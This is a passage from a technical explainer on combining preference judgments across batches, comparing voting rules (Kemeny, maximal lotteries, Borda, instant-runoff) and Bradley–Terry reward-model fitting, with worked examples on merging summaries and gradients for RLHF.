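|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 2 ACB, 2 CBA, 2 BAC | 2–4 | 4–2 | 2–4 |
| Group Y | 2 ABC, 1 BAC | 2–1 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| Pooled | all nine | 4–5 | 7–2 | 5–4 |

The ballots in group X form a cycle: A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, all by 4–2. Each option comes first on two ballots, second on two and last on two, so a rule that treats voters and options equally must declare a three-way tie. In group Y, A is the Condorcet winner. A is therefore the only winner the groups share, and reinforcement requires the pool to elect A alone. But B is the Condorcet winner in the pool, where it beats both A and C by 5–4.

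The proof also works for a rule that breaks the tie. Suppose the rule elects only C in group X. Because the cycle is symmetric among the options, we can relabel the ballots in group Y so that C wins there and A becomes the Condorcet winner of the pool. A similar relabeling works if the rule elects only B. The argument uses only half of reinforcement, namely that a shared winner must remain among the winners.

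Brandt and colleagues worked out how few voters are enough to make the conflict unavoidable with three options.

| Requirement, besides electing the Condorcet winner | Fewest voters |
|---|---|
| Shared winners remain among the pooled winners | 9 |
| Full reinforcement | 8 |
| Full reinforcement, with voters and options treated equally | 5 |

They found the eight-voter result with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether any assignment of outcomes can satisfy a list of logical conditions. They have a short proof for rules that treat voters equally, but no human-readable proof for the general case. All three numbers are exact. For example, the team constructed a rule that uses an elaborate point system to break ties, always elects the Condorcet winner, and satisfies full reinforcement with up to seven voters. These limits are low for preference data. Zhang and colleagues had at least ten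 people judge the responses to each prompt, so a project of that size that collected rankings would exceed all three limits.

The five-voter proof uses the ballots ABC, ABC, BAC, BCA and CAB, split into a pair (ABC and BAC) and a cycle (ABC, BCA and CAB). The cycle must be a three-way tie. In the pair, A and B are in symmetrical positions, so they either both win or both lose. C can't win the pair. If it did, adding a CAB ballot, which C wins, would make C a winner on the three ballots combined, even though A beats both rivals 2–1 on them. A and B therefore tie in the pair as well as in the cycle, and reinforcement requires them to tie on all five ballots. But A beats both B and C 3–2 on those five, so it should win alone.

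These five ballots also show what scoring rules give up to satisfy reinforcement. A and B each come first twice, second twice and last once, so every scoring rule gives them the same total, and none can elect A alone. With 11 ballots, A can lose outright. Suppose four annotators submit ABC, three BCA, two BAC and two CAB. A beats each rival 6–5, but B has five first places to A's four, two last places to A's three, and the same number of second places. B therefore wins under any scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for last, as long as second place gets no more than first and no less than last.

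If A beats B head-to-head in both batches, it also beats B in the pool, because the margins add (the next section uses this to merge whole tables of margins). An option that is the Condorcet winner in every batch is therefore the Condorcet winner in the pool. If two batches have different Condorcet winners, a rule that elects them picks no common winner, so reinforcement doesn't apply. So a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can fail reinforcement only when at least one batch has no Condorcet winner.

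How often that happens depends on the number of options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reports simulations with 15 voters, using a spatial model of preferences common in political science, in which a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options but 59% with 50. The paper also cites a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that cycles probably aren't widespread. This evidence comes mostly from politics, and rankings of chatbot responses may differ. Still, it suggests the conflict will matter less when annotators rank four responses than when a project ranks dozens of models.

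### Kemeny: agreement on the whole ranking

One way to avoid the conflict is to have each batch report a whole ranking and to require reinforcement only when two batches return the same one. Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is then the only neutral rule that satisfies both reinforcement and a version of Condorcet's principle. Under their version, if a majority prefers A to B, the ranking never puts B immediately above A. If A and B are tied, swapping them where they are adjacent gives an equally good ranking. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because any option immediately above it would be one that it beats.

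Kemeny satisfies reinforcement for rankings for the same reason that Borda satisfies it for winners. A ranking's score is the number of pairwise judgments that agree with it, so its score in the pool is the sum of its scores in the batches. A ranking with the highest score in both batches therefore has the highest total, and any ranking that ties with it in the pool must have tied with it in each batch.

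But when two batches agree only on the winner, Kemeny can still elect a different option in the pool. A small example with no ties shows this:

| | Ballots | Kemeny ranking | Agreements | Agreements with B, A, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 3 ABC, 2 BAC | A, B, C | 13 of 15 | 12 |
| Batch 2 | 4 ACB, 3 CBA, 3 BAC | A, C, B | 18 of 30 | 16 |
| Pooled | all 15 | B, A, C | 28 of 45 | 28 |

A comes first in both batches, but B comes first in the pool, where it beats each rival 8–7. The ranking B, A, C is a close second in batch 1 and joint second in batch 2. Each batch's winning ranking does less well in the other batch, so the pooled scores of A, B, C (27) and A, C, B (26) are lower than that of B, A, C. Brandt and colleagues note that with three options, several other well-known rules, including ranked pairs and beat path, pick the same winners as Kemeny. These rules therefore also pick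 A in each batch and B in the pool.

A guarantee that applies only when batches agree on the whole ranking is weak. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) shows that instant-runoff also satisfies it, if we rank options by the order in which they drop out. The 26-ballot example doesn't contradict this, because its two batches return different rankings, A > B > C and A > C > B. As the number of options grows, batches become less likely to return exactly the same ranking, and a single swap near the bottom makes the guarantee inapplicable. Smith's version for scoring rules still applies to every pair on which the batches agree.

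Boehmer and colleagues also describe rules that preserve agreement at one end of the ranking. Under instant-runoff, if each batch puts the same option last, so does the pool, because the option with the fewest first places in each batch also has the fewest in total. Kemeny does not guarantee that agreement is preserved at either end. Repeatedly removing the option with the lowest Borda score preserves agreement on the last option and always puts a Condorcet winner first, but it requires new totals after each removal, which the section on second rounds discusses.

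Another drawback of Kemeny is that finding the best ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case. Checking that a proposed ranking is the best one is also hard, so Boehmer and colleagues worry that outsiders couldn't audit the result. Neither is a problem for four responses to one prompt, because a computer can score all 24 rankings immediately, but both become difficult for longer lists, such as a leaderboard of 100 models.

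### Maximal lotteries: agreement on the odds

It is also possible to keep agreement on the outcome as the condition for merging and change what counts as an outcome. A lottery gives each option a probability of winning. Write *p(a)* for the probability of option *a*, and *M(a, b)* for the number of people who prefer *a* to *b* minus the number who prefer *b* to *a*. A lottery is maximal if, for every option *b*,

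$$\sum_a p(a)\,M(a,b) \geq 0$$

On average, then, at least as many people prefer the lottery's pick to *b* as prefer *b* to the pick. At least one maximal lottery always exists, even when majority preferences form a cycle, and linear programming finds one quickly. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery picks that option with probability 1.

Brandl and colleagues show that if a lottery is maximal in each of two groups, it is maximal in their pool. This property, which they call population-consistency, corresponds to the left-hand half of reinforcement. It holds because margins add, so if the sum in the formula is at least zero for each group, it is at least zero for the pool. But if we replace every margin with its cube, the resulting rule still elects Condorcet winners but violates population-consistency once there are enough options.

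This is compatible with the 15 ballots in the Kemeny example. In batch 1, A is the Condorcet winner and gets a probability of 1. Batch 2 is a cycle in which A beats C by 4, C beats B by 4, and B beats A by 2. Kemeny ranks A first in this batch, but the maximal lottery gives A 40%, B 40% and C 20%. This lottery breaks even against A, for instance, because 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The two batches have different lotteries, so the pool need not elect A, and its lottery gives B a probability of 1.

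The other half of reinforcement can fail when lotteries tie. Suppose one batch has the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, and another has their exact reverses. Both batches return a lottery that gives A, B and C equal probability. In the pool, every margin is zero, so every lottery is maximal, including the one that always picks A. Brandl and Brandt (2026) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that the maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd. Full reinforcement therefore holds if the pool contains an odd number of ballots.

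Maximal lotteries also handle near-copies well, which matters if a language model writes several versions of the same answer. Suppose three annotators prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. Borda elects A. If B′, a slightly worse version of B, is added, the ballots become three A, B, B′ and two B, B′, A, and Borda elects B with 7 points to A's 6. The maximal lottery still picks A, which beats both B and B′ 3–2.

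In general, if annotators always rank a set of options next to each other, adding another version to the set doesn't change the chances of the options outside it. The versions in the set divide its share according to how annotators rank them against each other. Brandl and colleagues call this composition-consistency, and prove that under mild conditions maximal lotteries are the only rule that combines it with population-consistency. Their proof describes groups by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extend the result to finite groups, and show that no rule without lotteries can combine population-consistency with even the weaker requirement that copies don't affect the chances of other options.

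The drawback of this combination is that the winner is sometimes chosen at random. Brandl and colleagues accept that this would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but find it more reasonable for choices people make repeatedly, such as where to have lunch. A maximal lottery randomizes only when there is no Condorcet winner. Across several models of voter preferences with up to 30 options, it gave a positive probability to fewer than four options on average.

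Chance is less of an objection for a chatbot, which normally samples its responses anyway. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes replacing the aggregation in standard RLHF with maximal lotteries. It proves that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to at least tie any competing model in pairwise comparisons, reproduces them. Merging is harder if the goal is an ordinary reward model, which has to score every option. In a worked example in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which uses voting rules to compare AI agents, the lottery gives one option a probability of 1 and all the others zero, so it doesn't show which came second.

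Even a lottery over all the options doesn't always contain enough information to merge batches. With two options, the maximal lottery follows the majority, so a 5–4 win and a 9–0 win give the same result. Random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and returns their favourite, does merge. Its lottery is the share of first places, so the pooled lottery is the average of the batch lotteries, weighted by batch size. In the 15-ballot example, batch 1 gives A 60% and B 40%, while batch 2 gives A 40%, B 30% and C 30%. The weighted average is about 47% for A, 33% for B and 20% for C, the same as in the pool. But the rule picks A most often, although a majority prefers B to A, and it picks C one time in five, although 12 of the 15 annotators prefer A to C.

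## What each batch must keep

Winners, rankings and lotteries leave out information that may be needed for the pooled count. Counts are easier to merge because they can be added together. A good working rule is to keep a summary of each batch that can be added to the others, and apply the voting rule only once, to the total.

First-place counts, Borda scores and margins all add, because a ballot contributes the same amount whichever batch it is in. We can therefore merge two margin matrices entry by entry. Take the 15 ballots from the Kemeny example. Batch 1 has three ABC and two BAC, and batch 2 has four ACB, three CBA and three BAC. With rows and columns in the order A, B, C, each entry is the number of annotators who prefer the row's option minus the number who prefer the column's:

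$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&5\\-1&0&5\\-5&-5&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-2&4\\2&0&-4\\-4&4&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&9\\1&0&1\\-9&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In batch 1, three annotators prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so the entry in A's row and B's column is 3 − 2 = 1. In batch 2, four prefer A and six prefer B, so the entry is −2, and the two entries add up to −1. B's row of the totals shows that B beats each rival by one vote. Kemeny therefore ranks B first in the pooled data, although it ranks A first in each batch.

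The total also gives the Borda result. Each option takes part in 30 comparisons, two on each of 15 ballots. A's margins sum to 8, so it wins 19 comparisons and loses 11. B wins 16 and C wins 10, so Borda elects A. A project that keeps its margins and batch sizes can therefore decide between Borda and Kemeny later.

As this example shows, a rule can elect the same option in two batches and a different one in the pool, and still be composable from summaries. The same is true of instant-runoff. To merge the batches in the earlier 26-ballot example correctly, we need to know how many first places each option would have after any possible set of eliminations:

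| Options still in the race | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4, 6, 3 | 4, 3, 6 | 8, 9, 9 |
| A, B | 7, 6 | 10, 3 | 17, 9 |
| A, C | 10, 3 | 7, 6 | 17, 9 |
| B, C | 10, 3 | 7, 6 | 17, 9 |

A is eliminated based on the top line of the pooled column. B then beats C 17–9 in the bottom line, which is the correct pooled result.

### The smallest summary that is enough

Could a batch keep less than this? Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues (2009), in *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate*, made the question precise. Two batches P and Q of the same size are equivalent under a rule *f* if, for every set of further ballots R,

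$$f(P + R) = f(Q + R)$$

Two batches can share a summary only if they are equivalent, so a rule needs one summary for each equivalence class. The rule's compilation complexity is the number of bits in its smallest sufficient summary, which equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of equivalence classes, rounded up.

Chevaleyre and colleagues give an example with four voters. All four submit ABC in the first batch, while two submit ABC and two submit ACB in the second. The batches are equivalent under plurality, because A has all four first places in both. They aren't equivalent under Borda, because if three BCA ballots arrive later, B beats A 10–8 with the first batch but ties A at 8 with the second.

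Under plurality, any difference in the counts can matter. A wins both a batch that splits 5–4 and one that splits 6–3, but if each gains two votes for B, B wins the first 6–5 while A still wins the second 6–5. The smallest summary that is sufficient for plurality is therefore the list of first-place counts. With 100 annotators and four responses, there are 176,851 possible lists, so storing one takes 18 bits. Storing only the winner would take two bits, and storing all 100 full rankings would take 459.

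The 5–4 and 6–3 batches also show why it isn't enough to record which option wins each head-to-head comparison. Even Copeland's rule, which elects the option with the most head-to-head wins, needs the margins when batches are merged. *Voting Compilation Revisited* (Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet, 2026) explains this and collects the smallest sufficient summaries for many rules, including most of those below. The table counts how many numbers each summary contains for *m* options.

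| Rule | What to keep | Size | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality or Borda | One total per option | m | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Kemeny, Copeland and other rules that use pairwise majorities | Margins | m(m−1)/2 | 6 | 10 | 45 |
| Plurality with a runoff between the top two | First-place counts and margins | m(m+1)/2 | 10 | 15 | 55 |
| Instant-runoff | First-choice counts within every subset | m(2^(m−1) − 1) | 28 | 75 | 5,110 |
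| Modal rule | Full tally of rankings | m! | 24 | 120 | 3,628,800 |

The modal rule elects the top option of the most common ranking, so it needs the full tally. Instant-runoff with five responses needs at most 75 first-place counts. The counts within each subset of responses add up to the batch size, so we can drop one count per subset and keep 49 counts plus the batch size. With four responses, keeping the full tally is simpler because it has only 24 lines.

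A batch of 200 ballots fills at most 200 of the tally's 3,628,800 possible lines, but sharing the tally still amounts to handing over the raw data.

Xia and Conitzer (2010), in *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, studied how fast the smallest summaries grow. For *k* ballots over *m* options, Borda needs a number of bits roughly proportional to *m* log(*km*). Any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner needs at least roughly *m*² log *k*, once there are many more ballots than options, so no encoding can keep the summary from growing with the number of pairs. A leaderboard of 100 models needs 4,950 margins, compared with 100 Borda totals.

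They also show that a batch can keep less if we know how many ballots are still to come. Suppose A has ten first places, B has three, and four ballots remain. B couldn't catch up even if it had five, so we can raise its count to five, subtract five from both, and store 5 and 0. If no ballots remain, the batch needs to keep only the winner. For most rules, this is the only case in which it can discard everything else.

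*Voting Compilation Revisited* identifies one exception, a veto rule of the kind that Chambers's theorem allows. This rule elects the highest option on a fixed priority list among those that anyone ranked first, so keeping only the current winner is always enough.

Some other summaries can be merged without addition. The minimax rank rule elects the option whose worst position across all ballots is best. If A's worst position is second in one batch and fourth in another, its worst position in the pool is fourth. We therefore merge batches by taking the larger worst-position number for each option.

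Small summaries have benefits beyond saving storage. Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009) point out that if every district publishes its Borda scores, anyone can add them and check the national result. Xia and Conitzer note that officials can discard the individual ballots, which protects voters' privacy but makes the result harder to verify later. This protection is weaker for small batches. If five annotators compare A with B and the margin is 5, the summary reveals every annotator's choice.

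### When nobody ranks all the options

We can only combine the preferences that annotators have given, and they often see just a few of the options. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) studies which winners we can still find in that case. In its model, each query names up to *t* of the *m* options and returns the exact share of the population that holds each ranking of them. Real projects collect less information, because they ask only a sample of people.

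Even with these perfect answers, when *t* is less than *m*, no method can guarantee a better chance of naming the plurality or instant-runoff winner than the 1/*m* chance from random guessing, however many queries it makes.

For three options, the proof starts with two populations. In the first, half the people rank the options ABC and half rank them CBA. In the second, half rank them BAC and half rank them CAB. Every pair of options is tied in both populations, so queries about two options get the same answers from each. But B gets no first places in the first population and half of them in the second.

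This isn't yet enough, because C has half the first places in both populations and would always be a correct answer as a joint winner. Halpern and colleagues fix this by mixing copies of the two populations with the options renamed. For three options, this produces the following populations, each with its four rankings in equal shares:

| Rankings | First places for A, B, C | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|
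| ABC, ACB, BCA, CBA | 2, 1, 1 | A |
| BAC, BCA, ACB, CAB | 1, 2, 1 | B |
| CAB, CBA, ABC, BAC | 1, 1, 2 | C |

The winner comes first on half of the ballots and last on the other half, so it ties with both rivals, and the rivals tie with each other. A method that relies on pairwise comparisons therefore gets the same information whether the winner is A, B or C. Its chances of picking A, B and C add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the three cases it has at most a one-third chance of picking the winner.

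With more options, A and B always sit next to each other in the starting population, and each remaining option goes above or below them at random. A comes just before B if the number of options above them is even, and just after B if it is odd. Of the two, only A can come first in the whole ranking, because with no options above them the number is zero, which is even. If a query leaves out any of the other options, we can't tell whether the number above A and B was even or odd, and the two appear in either order equally often. If it leaves out A or B, the ranking doesn't show their order. Rankings of all but one option therefore still don't reveal the plurality winner.

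For instant-runoff, Halpern and colleagues combine a similar construction with a majority cycle. A version with five ballots is enough for three options. Start with ACB, BAC and CBA, then add two more ballots:

| Added ballots | Drops out | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| BAC, CAB | A | C beats B 3–2 |
| ABC, CBA | B | A beats C 3–2 |
| ACB, BCA | C | B beats A 3–2 |

In every row, the pairwise results are that A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, all by 3–2, but each row has a different instant-runoff winner.

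Borda needs only pairs, since a response's score is its number of pairwise wins. Larger queries allow more scoring rules. Suppose there are four responses and annotators pick the best of three, with every set of three judged equally often. An annotator's first choice wins all three sets that contain it, and their second choice wins only the set that leaves out the first. Counting wins therefore gives 3 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for the others. This rule resembles plurality but can elect a different winner.

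The difference grows with the number of options. If there are ten responses and annotators pick the best of four, first place earns 84 points, second place 56 and third place 35. Halpern and colleagues prove that the scoring rules available from rankings of *t* options are exactly those based on how often an option comes first, second and so on within sets of *t* options.

Borda also requires every pair to appear in at least one query. Ten responses make 45 pairs, and a set of four covers six of them, so we need at least eight sets. If we can query only two of the three pairs among three options, no method can guarantee more than a 50% chance of finding the Borda winner. A margin matrix should therefore distinguish missing comparisons from ties, since both might otherwise appear as zero.

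The effect of showing annotators two to four responses depends on how many responses are competing. If a prompt has four responses and everyone sees all of them, as in the data of Zhang and colleagues, first-place counts are enough to find the plurality winner. Borda, Kemeny and instant-runoff also require the order of the other three. If a project compares 20 models by showing annotators up to four responses at a time, it generally can't find the plurality or instant-runoff winner among all 20, however many annotators it has. It can still use Borda and the rules that use margins.

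This impossibility is a worst-case result and need not apply when preferences are clear. If A beats B by 80–20 and C by 80–20 among the same 100 annotators, at most 40 of them rank anything above A. At least 60 therefore rank A first, so A wins under both plurality and instant-runoff. When results are closer, a project could at least estimate the outcome by asking a random sample of annotators to rank everything.

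The positive results for Borda also assume that every query goes to the same population. If one vendor's annotators compare A with B and another's compare B with C, the matrix will have entries for both pairs, but together they won't describe any single group's preferences.

### Adding and multiplying scores

If annotators give numerical scores, the simplest summary is the sum of the scores for each response and the number of people who scored it. Relative utilitarianism, which adds rescaled utilities, is also composable if each batch keeps these sums. It failed in the earlier example because the batch's summary contained only a preference. If the summary instead contains the batch's totals of 1, 0.5 and 0, adding the third person's 0, 0.5 and 1 gives the correct three-way tie. We should rescale each person's scores once and never rescale the batch totals.

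Multiplication works in much the same way, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997) surveys more than forty theorems about scoring methods and leaves out methods that multiply because the theory is entirely parallel. The choice between adding and multiplying still affects the result. Adding 10 to all of one annotator's scores never changes a ranking by sums, but doubling them can. If scores are positive and the ranking is by products, doubling them never changes it, but adding 10 can.

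The geometric mean of *n* scores is the *n*th root of their product. To merge two batches of sizes n₁ and n₂ with geometric means G₁ and G₂, we have to weight them by size:

$$G = \left(G_1^{\,n_1}\, G_2^{\,n_2}\right)^{1/(n_1+n_2)}$$

Suppose three annotators score a response 1, 1 and 64. The geometric mean is 4. If we merge scores in pairs without weights, combining the two 1s first and then the 64 gives 8, while combining a 1 with the 64 first and then the other 1 gives about 2.8. Weighting each intermediate mean by the number of scores in it gives 4 in either order.

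*Maximal Lottery-Lotteries*, a post by lorxus on the forum LessWrong, uses this property to join electorates of different sizes. A lottery-lottery is a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries over the options. The post proposes choosing one that maximises the geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities. It argues that joining groups of voters two at a time gives the same answer as considering everyone at once, because geometric means weighted by population can be merged in any order.

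This works only if each group also uses a geometric mean internally. The post's formula for joining two groups uses the ordinary average within each group, which can give a different answer when a group has more than one voter. The post acknowledges that the work is provisional, though friends and some strangers have checked the proofs.

Lotteries also require a much larger summary, because one geometric mean per option is enough to choose a single option but not a lottery. Suppose one annotator values A at 1 and B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 1. Both options have a geometric mean of 0, but a coin toss between them gives each annotator an expected utility of 0.5, so its geometric mean is 0.5. If both annotators instead valued both options at 0, each option would still have a geometric mean of 0, but so would the coin toss.

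### What to store for each judgment

Summaries are useful for sharing data between organisations, but whoever collects the judgments should keep the records from which they can build other summaries later. For each judgment, these are the most useful fields:

- a unique ID, because adding batches counts a judgment twice if it appears in both
- the prompt and every response shown, including those the annotator didn't choose, with the model version that wrote each one
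- the annotator's original answer (a choice, ranking or grade), before any rounding or majority vote
- separate codes for a tie, a skipped question and a pair that the annotator never saw
- the rating scale and the version of the instructions
- a pseudonymous annotator ID that stays the same across batches, which makes it possible to rescale each person's scores
- the batch, date, country and vendor, so that others can regroup the data
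- any weight that the project gives the judgment, stored separately from the answer

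## Fitting one reward model from several batches

Organisations can also fit a single reward model together without exchanging their judgments. Start with a fixed set of responses, each with its own reward. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the rewards that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the recorded choices. Each judgment contributes one term. If response *w* beat response *l*, the term is ln σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. The pooled log-likelihood is therefore the sum of the batches' log-likelihoods:

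$$\ell_{\text{pool}}(r) = \sum_{\text{batches } b}\;\sum_{(w,l)\in b} \ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Judgments with the same winner and loser contribute identical terms, so for each batch we only need to keep the number of times each response beat each other response. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, fits its scores from these counts. We can merge two weeks of votes by adding the counts and fitting once.

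Even the full table of wins is more than the fit needs. The log-likelihood can be rearranged as

$$\ell(r) = \sum_i W_i\, r_i \;-\; \sum_{i<j} n_{ij} \ln\left(e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}\right)$$

where W_i is the total number of wins for response *i*, and n_ij is the number of times annotators compared *i* with *j*. Two batches with the same totals and the same comparison counts get the same rewards, whoever beat whom.

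A neural network computes rewards from text, and most of the responses it trains on appear in only a few comparisons, so a table of counts doesn't help much. Gradients add instead. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the log-likelihood fastest, and each judgment contributes

$$\left(1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)\right)\,\nabla (r_w - r_l)$$

to it. Each organisation can compute this sum for its own batch, and a server can add the sums and update the network. This reproduces pooled training exactly, as long as every batch computes its gradient at the same parameter values. The price is communication, because organisations send counts once but must send gradients at every training step. Two details are easy to get wrong. If batches send average gradients instead of sums, the server has to weight them by the number of comparisons, and any penalty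 on large rewards should enter once rather than once per batch.

### Why averaging fitted rewards fails

Fitting separate rewards to each batch and averaging them can be a mistake. Suppose three batches each contain 100 comparisons of A with B.

| | Wins for A | Fitted gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 98 of 100 | +3.89 |
| Batch 2 | 20 of 100 | −1.39 |
| Batch 3 | 20 of 100 | −1.39 |
| Average of the three gaps | | +0.37 |
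| Pooled data | 138 of 300 | −0.16 |

The average ranks A above B, but B won most of the comparisons, and the pooled model ranks B higher. The batches are the same size, so weighting the average by batch size gives the same result.

The logistic curve causes the reversal. A win rate of *p* corresponds to a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), which changes slowly near 50% and very fast near 0% or 100%. One more win for A would raise the gap by 0.06 in batch 2 but by 0.70 in the near-unanimous batch 1. An extra vote in batch 1 therefore moves the average more than 11 times as much.

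Summing gradients avoids this problem. With a starting gap of zero, the model predicts 50 wins for A in each batch. A won 48 more than that in batch 1 and 30 fewer in each of the other two, so the gradients are +48, −30 and −30. They sum to −12, which moves the model towards B.

A unanimous batch is worse still, because if A wins all 100 comparisons, no finite gap fits best. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes this as a general drawback of the model. The fitted gap then depends on technical settings, as it does for a single perfectly consistent annotator, and can dominate the average. Small batches are often unanimous by chance. If each annotator has an 80% chance of choosing A, a batch of five is unanimous for A about a third of the time.

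Averaging gives nearly the same gap as pooling when the batches are similar. If A wins 48, 46 and 44 comparisons in the three batches, the total is again 138, and the average gap and the pooled gap are both −0.16.

Fitted rewards can still be useful if we convert them back to wins before merging. A gap of 3.89 over 100 comparisons means 98 wins. With more responses, the fitted model predicts exactly as many total wins for each response as it had, so we can calculate those totals for each batch, add them and refit. This works only for a fixed set of responses, with unrounded and unpenalised rewards and a record of how often each pair came up. A batch that has all this could just as easily send its counts. (Further exchange can also correct an averaged estimate, as the section on second rounds explains.)

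### Why the fitted rewards follow Borda

At the best fit, a small change in any reward leaves the log-likelihood unchanged. Setting the derivative for response *i* to zero gives

$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The left side is the number of wins *i* had, and the right side is the number the model predicts. Now suppose annotators compared every pair *n* times. Divide both sides by *n* and add ½, which is σ(0), the model's prediction if *i* could be compared with itself:

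$$\frac{W_i}{n} + \frac{1}{2} = \sum_{\text{all } j} \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The sum now runs over the same responses for every *i*, so the right side is the same strictly increasing function of r_i for every response. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has more wins. A response's total wins are its Borda score, so ranking by reward gives the Borda ranking.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to come up. They included a penalty on squared rewards to cover cases where no finite fit exists. The penalty adds a positive multiple of r_i to the right side, which still increases with r_i, so the order stays the same.

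The argument holds only if the curve always rises. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic function with a curve that may have flat stretches. Two responses can then have different rewards but the same predicted win rates, so the paper recommends ranking them by Borda count instead of by reward.

For merging, the Borda link brings Smith's guarantee with it. If every batch compares every pair equally often, and every batch's model ranks A above B, the pooled model does too. (This can fail when some pairs come up more often than others, which the section on checking the grouping takes up.)

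Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The batch is also hidden context unless the model receives it as an input. In one subset of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one. When the two subsets disagree, a single model trained on both has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and the trade-off depends on win counts rather than on any decision about which matters more.

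Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which fits a distribution of rewards for each response rather than a single number. They report that it detected the conflict between the two HH-RLHF subsets without using the subset labels. The method shows which responses the batches disagree about, but it doesn't settle the trade-off.

### When rewards depend on features

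So far, the reward for each response could be set independently. A real reward model has to score new responses, so it computes rewards from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and training chooses the weights. This corresponds to keeping most of a language model fixed and training only a final linear layer.

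Ge and colleagues test two requirements. Pareto optimality, the earlier weak Pareto condition applied to the model's ranking, requires that ranking to respect every unanimous preference. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and the model can produce it. They prove that Bradley–Terry with linear rewards violates both, even if annotators rank every response. The theorem covers a large family of convex training losses, including the hinge loss (another common choice for learning from comparisons), so replacing the logistic curve with a similar one won't help.

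The proof uses six responses, but four are enough for the logistic loss. Suppose two annotators rank the responses A, B, C, D and one ranks them C, D, B, A.

| Response | Features | Total wins | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 6 | 0.85 |
| B | (1, 0) | 5 | 0.43 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.02) | 5 | −0.03 |
| D | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

All three annotators prefer C to D, but the model ranks D higher. The same model with weights of 1 and 6 on the two features would produce the majority's ranking, A, B, C, D. When the first weight is positive, the model ranks C above D only if the second weight is more than five times as large. The fitted weights are 0.43 and 0.85, so the second is only about twice the first. C and D have nearly the same features, so their comparison has little effect on the weights, and the 2–1 votes on the other pairs mostly determine them.

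If each response's reward could be set independently, C would rank well above D, because it has five wins to D's two. The violation therefore comes from the limited set of reward functions. A more flexible network is better able to avoid it, but Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and they don't estimate how often a trained reward model's ranking contradicts a unanimous preference. Exact merging doesn't prevent the violation either, because adding the batches' gradients reproduces the pooled model, which has the same violation.

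### Every vote or one label per comparison

When several annotators judge the same pair, a project can train on all their votes or on a single label for the majority's choice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) shows that training on every vote gives the Borda voting rule, while training on majority labels gives Copeland's rule.

The derivation is the same as before. With one label per pair, *n* is 1, and W_i is the Copeland score of response *i*, the number of rivals it beats by majority. The rewards are again in the same order as W_i.

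On the five rankings of colours from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, training on every vote gives red the highest reward. Training on majority labels puts blue first instead, because blue beats both red and green 3–2, while red beats only green.

The proof has a gap when there is a Condorcet winner, which is the main case the result is meant to cover. The proof sets the derivatives to zero, which requires a finite best fit, but a Condorcet winner wins every one of its majority labels, so its best reward is infinite. The penalty used by Siththaranjan and colleagues closes the gap, because the penalised equation still orders the rewards by majority wins.

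Xiao and colleagues use their result to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite the known problems with Borda. Most projects pay for only one label per comparison, so every label is trivially a majority label, and the fitted model ranks a Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one. This is correct, but a Condorcet winner among single labels may not be the response that a majority of annotators would choose. Suppose one response beats each of three rivals by 60–40 among all annotators, and a different randomly chosen annotator judges each pair. The probability that all three labels favour that response is 0.6³, or about 22%. Xiao and colleagues describe RLHF's good behaviour as largely incidental, a result of the cost of labelling.

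Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency, but no linear rule using only these labels can guarantee Pareto optimality. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label, so the labels don't show which preferences are unanimous. Their rule fills the ranking from the top. From the responses the model can place in each position, it chooses the one with the most majority wins. It never reverses a unanimous preference, and it satisfies both requirements. For a fixed set of responses, it is also composable from summaries, because win counts show both the majorities and the unanimous pairs.

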